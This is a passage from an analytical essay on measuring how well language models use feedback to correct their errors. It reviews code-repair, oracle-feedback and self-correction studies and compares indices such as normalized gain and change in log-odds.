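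To separate the two, Olausson and colleagues let stronger models write the explanations. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs succeeded when it explained its own errors, 20.1% when GPT-3.5 explained them and 39.3% when GPT-4 did. With the stronger models' explanations, repair also beat fresh attempts at every budget they tried, though the budget counted only programs, not the computation needed to run the stronger model. Code Llama could clearly use a good enough explanation, although the explanations may also have contained ideas that it could not have produced itself.

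Verma and İşcan gave their models only test results, which show that a program is wrong but not why. Their findings may not apply to feedback that includes a diagnosis. The findings also don't show how models would treat drafts by someone else, since every model revised its own programs. In the word-count experiment by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B did better with other models' drafts than with its own.

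Better explanations helped GPT-4 as well. Sixteen people, nearly all of them graduate students, explained what was wrong with 40 of its failed programs. With their explanations, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when it relied on its own. On the hardest problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases and the human ones in 7 of 80, so many of its failed repairs started from a mistaken diagnosis. This part of the study did not include fresh attempts, so it does not measure how much GPT-4 gained from feedback beyond another try.

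## What remains when the feedback is as good as possible

GPT-4 repaired far more programs when people explained its errors, so a model that revises badly may have received bad feedback. Researchers can rule this out with oracle feedback, which is written with access to the correct answer or solution. If every model gets near-perfect feedback, any remaining differences in the results must come from the models doing the revising.

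### Levels of oracle feedback

Perfect feedback can leave the revising model with a lot of work or almost none. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 36. It correctly works out that 47 × 30 = 1,410, then writes 47 × 6 = 272 instead of 282, and ends with 1,682.

| Level | Example | Work left to the revising model |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "Your answer is wrong." | Find the error, correct it and finish |
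| Location | "The second product is wrong." | Recalculate the product and add again |
| Explanation | "In the second product, you carried 3 instead of 4." | Redo the product with the right carry and add again |
| Full fix | "The second product is 282." | Add 1,410 and 282 |
| Answer | "The answer is 1,692." | Copy the answer |

The model has less arithmetic to do at each level down the table, so a failure is better evidence that it cannot use feedback. A success is weaker evidence that it can, because any model that can copy a number will pass at the last level. The word-removal test gave the full fix, while many later experiments gave only "wrong" or test results, which is one reason their findings are hard to compare.

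Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that the models they tested were generally poor at finding mistakes in a chain of reasoning, even clear-cut ones. When the researchers supplied only the true location of the mistake and sent the model back to that step, results improved on all five of their tasks. They concluded that the models' main weakness was finding errors rather than correcting them. But the procedure took the model straight to the faulty step, so it did not have to interpret a comment. The experiment therefore measured whether a model could write a better step, which is close to base capability.

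*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* compared three levels of feedback. A model planted a fault in a good answer, for example by deleting the part of a database command that limited it to inactive users. Because it had planted the fault, the model had exact information about what was wrong. It then wrote one message stating only that the answer was wrong, one describing the problem, and one explaining how to fix it. The small reviser was Qwen3-8B and the large one was Gemini 3 Flash. The percentages in brackets are shares of the faults that each reviser left unfixed without feedback.

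| Feedback | Fixed by the small model | Fixed by the large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| Something is wrong | 59.5% (20%) | 89.7% (25%) |
| What is wrong | 65.9% (33%) | 92.8% (46%) |
| How to fix it | 80.8% (62%) | 95.6% (68%) |

By the bracketed figures, the large model's lead was widest when the message identified the problem but not the fix, and it shrank to 6 points when the message included the fix. The base-capability view predicts this, but the evidence is thin. It comes from two models made by different companies, and the researchers tested the two weaker messages on only 400 faults per model. Without feedback, the large model would have left about 55 of those faults unfixed.

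### Guided and unguided revision by model size

*RefineBench*, the checklist benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests more model sizes, both with feedback on the missed requirements (guided refinement) and without feedback (self-refinement). The table shows models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The scores count only answers that met every requirement. The last column is an estimate that again treats each checklist as ten independent items.

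| Parameters | First attempt | Fifth attempt, no feedback | Fifth attempt, with feedback | Implied share of missed items fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5% | 0.2% | 22.7% | 66% |
| 7 billion | 2.7% | 1.6% | 44.8% | 75% |
| 14 billion | 5.8% | 5.2% | 53.2% | 75% |
| 32 billion | 6.2% | 3.7% | 57.6% | 78% |
| 70 billion | 6.5% | 6.6% | 59.3% | 79% |

Almost nothing improved without feedback at any size. With feedback, every model improved, and the implied share of items fixed rose gradually with size, from two thirds to about four fifths, with no sign of a threshold in this range. The models differ in more than size, however, since the 70-billion-parameter model is built on Llama and the others on Qwen. Lee and colleagues conclude that smaller open models "cannot perform either self-refinement or guided refinement". That is too strong, because one such model went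 from 5 complete answers in 1,000 to 227 with feedback.

Much of the benefit may have come from learning what the question required. In another test, Lee and colleagues gave models the complete checklist from the second attempt onward, without marking which items the answer had missed. By the fifth attempt, Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6% without the checklist and 69.7% with the missed items marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist and 94.7% with the missed items marked. For both models, the unmarked checklist alone produced about two thirds of the gain from guided refinement.

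A checklist like this could also have been given with the original question. If first attempts with the checklist scored as high as revisions with it, most of the apparent skill at using feedback would be skill at answering a better-specified question. Lee and colleagues did not run that comparison. They did find that models given feedback on only half of the items fixed those and struggled with the rest, so the models were at least responding to the content of the feedback.

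### The Feedback Friction experiment

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues asked whether strong models make full use of near-perfect feedback. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem. Before each new attempt, it saw all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

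The nine tasks were:

- **Mathematics:** AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH-500.
- **Factual questions:** TriviaQA and PopQA.
- **Multiple choice:** MMLU and MMLU Pro, which cover many subjects, and GPQA, which covers advanced science.
- **Multiplication:** 450 products of two five-digit numbers, and a version in which the model had to treat the digits as hexadecimal (base 16).

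The researchers compared three types of feedback. The simplest was only a statement that the answer was wrong. In the other two, either the solver itself or GPT-4.1 mini explained the error. The explaining model had the correct final answer for every task, and also a full solution for AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and the multiplication tasks. Only the GPT-4.1 mini version is suitable for comparing solvers, because every solver then gets feedback from the same model.

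The researchers instructed the feedback model not to reveal the answer, and a program replaced it with "[masked]" if it appeared anyway. In the multiplication tasks, they also masked the partial products, since otherwise the solver would only have had to add them up.

More detailed feedback helped. With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, Maverick finished at 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it learned only that it was wrong. The corresponding gains were 33.3 and 13.1 points for Scout, and 26.7 and 6.6 points for Llama 3.3. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer and more powerful models may be more receptive to good feedback. The AIME results hardly support this, because the difference between gains of 26.7 and 33.3 points is two problems.

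Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. Even the best models finished below the "target accuracy", by 15 to 25 percentage points on AIME (roughly five to eight problems) and 3 to 8 on GPQA.

### How the target is calculated

Target accuracy is the score of an ideal model that acts on all the feedback it receives. It can be below 100% because some of the feedback is wrong or unclear. The paper defines it only in words and bases it on a classification of the problems that remained unsolved. A formula that fits the description is

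target = F + (1 − F)r

where F is the final accuracy and r is the share of unsolved problems that the researchers put down to the solver's resistance to feedback. If a model finishes at 80% and resistance accounts for 70% of the rest, the target is 94% and the shortfall is 14 points. A target of this kind could also replace 100% as the ceiling when one adjusts gains for headroom.

The shortfall is then (1 − F)r, so its meaning depends on whether the failures were classified correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the two Claude solvers' failures by reading the record of each one and choosing a cause.

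| Task | Solver | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
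| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 with thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Poor feedback was common on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, where the feedback model had the correct answer but no worked solution. Evidently, the answer alone is not enough to make feedback near-perfect. Some of the percentages also rest on very few cases. For example, 85.7% and 14.3% would fit six and one out of seven problems.

It is hard to believe that none of the feedback on AIME was poor. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in a student's solution, and the models struggled even when given the reference solution. GPT-4.1 mini had a similar task on competition problems, and o4-mini then had to detect every case where GPT-4.1 mini got it wrong.

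One of the paper's examples of resistance is doubtful. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, Scout chose wheat over rice, barley and millet, and mentioned the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. It then received feedback that treated this answer as a mistake and included a hint to identify the cereal that breeders had first targeted for higher yields. Scout chose wheat again. But Borlaug's early work in Mexico was on wheat, and many histories begin the Green Revolution there, so according to those histories, following the hint leads back to wheat.

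Two people checked 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. The labels are therefore consistent, but the meaning of "resistance" is still unclear, because it covered any case in which the model failed to incorporate the feedback properly. O4-mini could also label a failure "too complicated", for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but the published results do not list this category separately. If it was counted under "other", then o4-mini attributed none of the AIME failures to the difficulty of the mathematics. Failed attempts alone can hardly establish that, because a model may write the same wrong answer whether it ignores a correction or cannot carry it out.

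### Could the models have carried out the fix?

The two multiplication tasks suggest that inability matters a great deal. Both Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model got above 20% on the hexadecimal version after ten attempts. The tasks used the same problem format, feedback model and layout for worked solutions. If the Claude models had a general resistance to feedback, it should have held them back in both tasks. The main difference was the arithmetic, although Jiang and colleagues note that the feedback was also worse on the hexadecimal problems, which lowered the target.

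A model could understand its feedback fully and still fail at multiplying five-digit numbers, as a rough calculation shows. Multiplying two of them by hand takes 25 single-digit products. A model that gets each product right 85% of the time will complete only about 2% of its attempts without an error, so it will solve about 16% of the problems within ten independent attempts.

Asking models whether they understood the feedback doesn't help much, because they said yes more than 95% of the time, including when they went on to fail. In one problem, Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the center than to any corner. It assumed the region was a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4. The feedback pointed out that the region's boundaries are usually slanted, because they are the perpendicular bisectors of the lines from the center to the corners. Scout restated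 this correctly, said it had updated its approach, and then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

The remaining step was to show that each bisector cuts a quarter of the rectangle into two equal parts, which makes the answer 1/2. Scout may have failed at this step because it stuck with its first answer or because it could not do the geometry.

Other results from the same study show that feedback helped far more than retrying alone would have. Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times and grouped the questions by how often it succeeded. On 360 of the 450 ordinary multiplication problems, it succeeded at most about 10% of the time. Over ten attempts with feedback, its accuracy on these problems rose from 5.0% to 73.1%. Without feedback, it would have reached only about 63% even with a 10% chance of success on every retry, and its real chance per retry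 was probably lower. On 122 TriviaQA questions that it rarely got right, accuracy rose from 4.1% to 75.4%.

The model also corrected more of its errors with feedback when it was already close to solving the problem. On MMLU Pro, it corrected about 67% of its errors on questions it could rarely answer alone, and about 90% on those it usually answered correctly. Retrying would produce a similar pattern, so this does not prove that base capability governs the use of feedback. But it is some evidence against the idea that resistance to feedback has little to do with difficulty.

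In the published version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues report that models resist correction more on questions where they are confident. They measured confidence by semantic entropy, which is low when a model's answers to the same question nearly all mean the same thing. Confidence could be a real cause of resistance, but a model that gives one wrong answer almost every time will also tend to repeat it when it retries without feedback, so a retry control is needed here too.

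### The missing control

A better experiment would give the model the same corrected step in two ways. In the feedback condition, the model would see its failed draft and a message stating the corrected step. In the fresh condition, it would see the original problem with that step included as a given, without the draft or any criticism. Both conditions would allow the same number of attempts. In the fresh condition for the rectangle problem, the model would read that the perpendicular bisectors bound the region and then have to find the probability.

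Suppose a model finishes 40 out of 100 problems in the fresh condition and 25 in the feedback condition. Most of its 75 failures after feedback reflect limited base capability, because it could not finish 60 of the problems even when given the corrected step. The other 15 come from receiving the step as a comment on its own work. Larger models are better at the task if they finish more problems in both conditions and the gap stays the same, and they are better at using feedback if the gap closes while the fresh score does not change.

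The gap would still include the harm from seeing a failed draft, which was large in the code-repair experiments. Another condition could therefore show the model its draft with the wrong step already corrected. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) tested something similar on logic puzzles, with feedback on every wrong cell. The model reached its final accuracy in substantially fewer rounds when the researchers edited the corrections into its earlier answer than when they sent them as messages. The puzzles were equally hard either way, so part of the difficulty in ordinary dialogue probably comes from how the feedback is delivered.

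### Stopping at the right answer

Jiang and colleagues ended each exchange at the first correct answer, so accuracy could not fall. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this rule can contribute. The researchers asked models to review and improve their own answers. In one condition, they used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the models kept revising without the key.

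| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds of revision, no answer key | Answer key used for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

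Revision with the answer key always appeared to help, but revision without it always did harm because the models also changed right answers to wrong ones. Someone using such a model on a new problem has no answer key, so the last column overstates what they can expect.

Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a model that guessed among the options it had not yet tried would correct half its errors in two more tries. That would take GPT-3.5 to 87.9% and GPT-4 to 91.0%. GPT-3.5 did only slightly better, and GPT-4 did worse.

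Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, made a similar comparison with newer models. When five models revised their answers to a set of four-option mathematics questions without any outside signal, their accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points. With an oracle error signal, some models recovered more answers than random reshuffling did, and others recovered fewer.

On a four-option test such as GPQA, a model that never repeats a wrong answer will score 100% by the fourth attempt. Even a model that ignored its earlier guesses would reach about 96% if it started at 50% and picked an option at random on each of nine retries. Maverick's 96.5% with detailed explanations is therefore weak evidence that it understood the explanations.

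When told only that its answers were wrong, Maverick reached about 86% after ten attempts. Ruling out options already marked wrong takes no knowledge of science, so a lack of base capability cannot easily explain the remaining 14 points. Jiang and colleagues observed that models often kept returning to the same one or two options. This is some of the best evidence in the study that models fail to use feedback. However, the prompt only asked the model to answer again and did not suggest ruling options out. All the solvers except Claude with extended thinking also ran without random sampling, which makes repetition more likely.

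The researchers then had the Llama 4 models generate 25 answers in each round and used a program to discard any that the models had already given. Accuracy improved on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the target. Since the program kept track of the wrong answers, the improvement does not mean that the models had become better at using feedback.

### Feedback that gives the answer away

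Masking removes an answer only when the program detects it. The program will catch "42" but miss "one less than 43", and a description can identify a person without naming them. A model that only guesses the answer from such a clue still gets credit for correcting its reasoning. Larger models are probably better at guessing from these clues because they have learned more facts, so leaks could make the ability to use feedback appear to improve with model size.

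Researchers could check whether the feedback leaks the answer by giving a model the question and the feedback but not the failed draft. If its accuracy rises as much as the reviser's did, the feedback was working as a hint about the answer, and the experiment did not require revision. A stricter check would withhold the question too. If the model can still name the answer, the feedback almost certainly contains it.

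## How to adjust for the room left to improve

Even when models receive the same near-perfect feedback, their gains are hard to compare if some start with more room to improve than others. Researchers can correct for this in several ways, but each correction assumes something about how feedback works, and the choice of correction can determine which model appears to use feedback better.

### Three indices and their assumptions

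Let A be accuracy before feedback and F accuracy with it. The simplest index is the raw gain, F − A. Comparing models by raw gain assumes that feedback adds the same number of points whatever the value of A. This would be true if feedback corrected one error that every model made equally often. For example, if a tenth of the questions fail to specify the units, and every model gets those questions wrong until the feedback supplies them, feedback adds 10 points to every model's accuracy.

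Normalized gain, (F − A)/(1 − A), assumes that feedback repairs the same share of errors for every model.

The change in log-odds is

ln(F/(1 − F)) − ln(A/(1 − A))

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. This index assumes that feedback multiplies the odds by the same factor for every model, which might happen if feedback made each problem somewhat easier.

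Suppose feedback takes one model from 50% to 70%. The table shows where models with other starting scores would finish under each assumption.

| Accuracy before feedback | Equal points | Equal share of errors | Equal change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 46% | 21% |
| 30% | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% | 88% | 90% |
| 90% | impossible | 94% | 95% |

Normalized gain and log-odds give similar predictions for strong models but very different predictions for weak ones. A small model that rises from 10% to 21% has fixed only 12% of its errors, compared with 40% for the model that started at 50%, yet its log-odds have risen just as much. A graph of normalized gain against model size could therefore suggest that the ability to use feedback grows with size, even when the effect in log-odds is constant.

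In general, if feedback multiplies the odds by k, normalized gain equals

A(k − 1)/(1 + A(k − 1))

which rises with A. This could account for some of the correlation between first-attempt accuracy and normalized gain in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, even if the better models used feedback no better.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they report how a treatment changes a risk. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) illustrates it with Russian roulette. One bullet in six chambers kills a sixth of the players who would otherwise have lived, whatever their baseline risk. This adds almost 17 percentage points to the death rate in a healthy group, but only about 8 in a group where half would have died anyway. Normalized gain has the same structure with failures in place of survivors, since it is constant when feedback removes the same fraction of every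 model's failures. The right index therefore depends on the mechanism, and nobody knows in advance what the mechanism is for feedback.

One can test an assumption about headroom before relying on it. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined automatic edits to prompts, which are a different kind of help from feedback. If edits repaired a fixed share of errors, they should have added more points where there was more headroom, but headroom hardly predicted the gain (rank correlation of 0.047). Dividing the gain by headroom would then be misleading, because an edit that added 2 points would score 67% at a starting accuracy of 97% but only 7% at 70%.

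### Normalized gain in physics teaching

Normalized gain became popular through research on physics courses. In *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998), the physicist Richard Hake gathered results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with a total of 6,542 students, who took a multiple-choice test of basic concepts before and after the course. Average starting scores ranged from 18% to 71%, so he needed a way to compare courses whose students started with very different levels of knowledge.

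Raw gain correlated negatively with the starting score (−0.49), because classes that started higher had less left to gain. Final scores correlated positively with the starting score (+0.55). Normalized gain was almost uncorrelated with it (+0.02), and Hake concluded that this index allowed a fair comparison. Traditional lecture courses averaged a normalized gain of 0.23, while courses with more discussion and practical activity averaged 0.48.

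A correlation near zero is weaker support than it looks, because the survey mixed two teaching methods with very different gains. *Interpreting FCI scores* (Coletta and Phillips, 2005) covers only interactive courses. Across its 38 classes with 2,948 students, classes with higher starting scores also had higher normalized gains. For 65 of the students, scores on a separate test of scientific reasoning predicted normalized gains even better than starting scores did.

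Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, found a correlation of 0.43 between starting scores and normalized gain in 89 science and mathematics courses. They preferred Cohen's d, which divides the raw gain by the standard deviation of the scores and had almost no correlation with the starting score. The choice of measure affected whether courses appeared fair to men and women. Men started with higher scores in 41 of 43 courses. They benefited more than women in 33 of the 43 courses by normalized gain, but in only 22 by Cohen's d.

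Other evidence is mixed. Nissen and colleagues cite earlier work that found a bias toward students with low starting scores. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016) reports that a later review of published results found no correlation.

In 2020, Coletta and Steinert replied that Nissen and colleagues had left out a variable, students' ability. They argued that more able students start with higher scores and also learn more from the same teaching, so a correlation between starting score and normalized gain does not mean that normalized gain is biased. They recommended continuing to use it alongside a separate measure of students' abilities. *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used to analyze concept inventories* (Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues, 2024) also defends its use for these tests.

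Coletta and Steinert's argument is convincing as a defense of the index, but it limits what normalized gain can show about language models, because what they call "ability" corresponds to base capability. If more capable models repair a larger share of their errors because they are better at the task, normalized gain will measure that share accurately but won't isolate the use of feedback. Dividing by headroom removes an arithmetical limit on improvement, but not the influence of base capability.

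### One experiment, three conclusions

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the large and the small model revised the same flawed responses with and without feedback. In 1,000 of the cases, the responses came from real conversations in which the user had objected to them. The researchers tried to keep only objections that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, so a request to make a pasta recipe vegan would not count.

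The planted errors were in answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in programming and mathematics. Each answer had four faulty versions: one with cause and effect reversed, one missing a crucial detail, one with a wrong name or number, and one with a logical condition inverted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

Every draft was flawed, so first-attempt accuracy would be zero for both models. The table therefore uses the share of drafts each model fixed without feedback as the starting point.

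| Data and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Raw gain | Normalized gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, large model | 70% | 89% | 19 points | 63% | 1.24 |
| Real users, small model | 26% | 53% | 27 points | 36% | 1.17 |
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 points | 68% | 1.24 |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 points | 61% | 1.55 |

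On the data from real users, the small model benefits more from feedback by raw gain, the large model benefits more by normalized gain, and the two are nearly equal by change in log-odds. Feedback multiplied the odds of success by about 3.5 for the large model and 3.2 for the small one, a difference well within sampling error. The paper's claim that smaller models "benefit far more substantially" is true only of raw gain on these data.

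The small model had the larger change in log-odds on the planted errors, so those results don't support the conclusion that feedback has a constant effect on log-odds. The paper's detailed tables give different figures for the small model, 49.2% without feedback and 80.8% with it, but these lead to the same rankings.

Including the cases with errors planted in creative writing reverses the ranking by log-odds, with a change of 2.23 for the large model and 1.58 for the small one. But these cases are less reliable. People who checked a sample found that only 59% of the changes to creative writing had made the response invalid, compared with 92% for the hard questions. The large model, Gemini 3 Flash, also planted the errors as well as revising them, and it may be better at spotting its own kind of error.

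A more serious problem with the scores from real conversations is that the judge agreed only weakly with people. When people checked 63 of its verdicts, Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 on the planted errors, where the right correction was known.

Judging errors affect the indices unequally. Suppose the judge wrongly failed 5% of the successful revisions and wrongly passed 5% of the failed ones. The true rates would then be about 72% and 93% for the large model, and 23% and 53% for the small one. The changes in log-odds would be 1.68 and 1.32, instead of the nearly equal 1.24 and 1.17. A kappa of 0.24 suggests considerably more disagreement than that, so the near match may be a coincidence.

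### Subtracting what a retry would have solved

The revisions without feedback make it possible to leave out the faults a model would have fixed anyway. More generally, let R be accuracy under a retry control. The feedback-specific share is

u = (F − R)/(1 − R)

The formula resembles normalized gain, but its baseline is the model's performance with extra attempts rather than on its first attempt. When a high normalized gain comes entirely from retries, F equals R and u is zero.

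The formula assumes that a model has two independent chances to solve a problem. It may succeed as it would have on a retry, with probability R, or it may succeed because of the feedback, with probability u. It fails only if both chances fail, so

1 − F = (1 − R)(1 − u)

and rearranging this gives u. For example, if retries solve 60% of the problems and feedback raises the total to 80%, then u is 50%.

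The assumption can fail because feedback may prevent some successes that a retry would have produced. In Verma's code-repair experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of tasks by blind resampling and 68.8% with test output. That makes u −24%, which is impossible for a probability. If R is instead taken from the placebo condition, which includes the same harm from the failed program, u is 0.

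The choice of control also matters for the planted errors. When the control is a message saying only that something is wrong, the score R is 89.7% for the large model and 59.5% for the small one. The score after full feedback, F, is 95.6% and 80.8%, so u is 57% and 53%. When the control is revision without any message, u is 68% and 62%.

Researchers can partly check the assumption if they publish results for individual problems. On the real conversations, the large model fixed 215 cases only when given feedback. Its total rose by only about 190, so with feedback it must also have failed on about 25 cases that it had fixed without it. u combines these losses with the gains, so it doesn't show them separately.

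Counting successes among the failed cases does not solve the problem. The large model repaired 215 of the roughly 300 cases it failed without feedback, or 72%, compared with a u of 63%. But some of those failures were probably bad luck, and a second revision without feedback would have fixed them. Running the control a second time would show how many.

### Noise near the ceiling

All the adjusted indices become unreliable when a model starts close to a perfect score. On a test of 100 problems, a model that starts at 50% has 50 errors, and each one it repairs adds 2 points to its normalized gain. A model that starts at 95% has five errors, so each repair adds 20 points. If a model reaches 100%, its log-odds are infinite.

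Luck on the first attempt also distorts the comparison. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% before feedback and 95% after it, for a normalized gain of 50%. If it scores 92% on its first attempt and 95% after feedback, its measured gain is 38%. If it scores 88% first and 95% after feedback, its measured gain is 58%. Chance alone therefore makes higher starting scores go with lower gains. A researcher can reduce this problem by running the first attempt several times and averaging the scores.

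Normalized gains can be averaged in two ways. McKagan and colleagues distinguish the gain of averages, which averages the scores first, from the average of gains, which calculates a gain for each student first. Researchers often don't state which they used. The difference could be large for a model tested on two benchmarks of 100 problems each. If it rises from 50 to 75 on one and slips from 96 to 95 on the other, its normalized gains are 50% and −25%, which average 12.5%. Pooling the problems gives 24 more correct answers out of 54 errors, or 44%. The single lost answer on the easier benchmark lowers the average of gains from 25% to 12.5%, but lowers the pooled gain only from 46% to 44%.

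Normalized gain is also a poor summary when right answers go back for revision. McKagan and colleagues report the criticism that the index implicitly treats losses as zero, although students do sometimes lose marks between tests. For language models, dividing the accounting identity by headroom gives

normalized gain = s − bA/(1 − A)

where s is the share of wrong answers repaired and b the share of right answers spoiled. At 50% accuracy, spoiling 3% of the right answers lowers normalized gain by 3 points. At 90%, it lowers it by 27. It is therefore better to report s and b separately.

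### Problems that no model can solve

Some test questions have a wrong answer in the key or more than one reasonable reading. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) corrected such questions while building a benchmark from GSM8K. One question asked how much more likely one result of rolling a die was than another. The answer could be 200 percent or 25 percentage points, depending on whether one divides or subtracts the probabilities.

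No amount of skill with feedback will reliably repair an error on such a question, unless the feedback reveals which reading the test expects. The remedy is to replace 100% with the highest attainable accuracy, c:

adjusted gain = (F − A)/(c − A)

Suppose 3% of the questions are unsolvable and two models each use feedback to correct half of their errors on the rest. One model's accuracy rises from 50% to 73.5%, and the other's from 90% to 93.5%. With a ceiling of 100%, their normalized gains are 47% and 35%, so the stronger model looks worse at using feedback. Setting the ceiling at 97% makes both gains 50%.

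Estimating the ceiling c takes work. Enevoldsen and colleagues ran a strong model on 20 versions of each problem and reviewed every problem where it made mistakes. The target accuracy in *Feedback Friction* can also serve as the ceiling. Removing faulty questions before the experiment is simpler, as long as the researchers remove them for every model.

### When the remaining errors differ in difficulty

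None of these adjustments helps if a strong model's remaining errors are harder to correct than a weaker model's. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, which found a lower correction rate in a stronger model, three models answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model then had to check its own wrong solutions and correct any errors it found, without outside feedback.

| Model | First-attempt accuracy | Errors | Errors corrected | 95% confidence interval |
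|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |

The strongest model made only 30 errors, and if it had corrected three more, its correction rate would have matched GPT-3.5's. The difference between DeepSeek and the other two models combined could easily be due to chance.

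Faulty questions could also explain much of the difference between the models. If 12 of the 500 questions were unsolvable and all three models got them wrong, DeepSeek would have corrected 5 of its 18 errors on solvable questions, or 28%, compared with 29% for GPT-3.5 and 32% for Claude. The paper does not report checking for such questions.

The evidence is stronger from a test that gave the models up to three rounds to check and solve each problem again. DeepSeek corrected only 20% of its errors, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Claude, a gap far too large to be chance. But DeepSeek did best with a different prompt, where each model first had to say where its error was and then received that location as a hint. DeepSeek corrected 27% of its errors, GPT-3.5 16% and Claude 13%.

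The paper attributes the result to the strong model making "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, rather than calculation errors. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. Claude fits this explanation less well. Only 37% of its errors were in calculation, yet it corrected slightly more than GPT-3.5 in a single round. Each model classified its own errors, so a model that misunderstood a problem may also have misclassified its error.

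Even if this explanation is wrong for these models, selection among the remaining errors can produce the same pattern. For example, a test might have 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard problems, and feedback might let any model repair 60% of its errors on medium problems and 10% of those on hard ones. A weak model that first solves only the easy problems then repairs 18 medium and 2 hard ones, or 40% of its 50 errors. A strong model that first solves the easy and medium problems then repairs 2 of its 20 errors, or 10%. The two models use feedback equally well on any given problem, but the weak one's normalized gain is four times as high. Switching among the three indices cannot correct this, because they all use only total scores, which don't show which problems the model failed.

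### Common errors and common drafts

One solution is to compare models only on problems that all of them got wrong. In the invented example, this leaves the 20 hard problems, and both models repair 10% of them. The drawback is that this common set can be no larger than the strongest model's set of errors. In the GSM8K experiment, it could have contained at most DeepSeek's 30 errors.

Even when models are compared only on problems they all failed, the comparison still needs a control in which they retry without feedback, because the same problem can be harder for one model than for another. Suppose a strong model solves a problem in six of ten attempts and a weak one in one of ten, and both happen to fail the first time. On a second attempt without feedback, the strong model has a 60% chance of success and the weak one 10%.

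The models' own wrong answers may also differ in how hard they are to fix, even on the same problem. One answer may have a slip in the last line, while another takes an approach that could never work. Giving every model the same flawed drafts and the same feedback removes this difference. It also lets researchers choose how many errors to test, so there are enough even for a strong model that makes few of its own.

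Giving the models the same drafts doesn't make them equal, however. The large model fixed far more of the planted errors than the small one even without feedback, so the result still depended on which index was used. Shared drafts also don't test how well a model can abandon its own answer, which matters in ordinary use.

With results for each problem, a statistical model can use all the data and still allow for difficulty. A suitable form would be

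log-odds of success = model's ability + problem's ease + β × feedback + γ × feedback × size

where feedback is 1 if the model received it and 0 if it did not, and size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, measured from the average. Here β is the effect of feedback on a model of average size, and γ shows whether larger models benefit more. A retry control would take the place of "no feedback".

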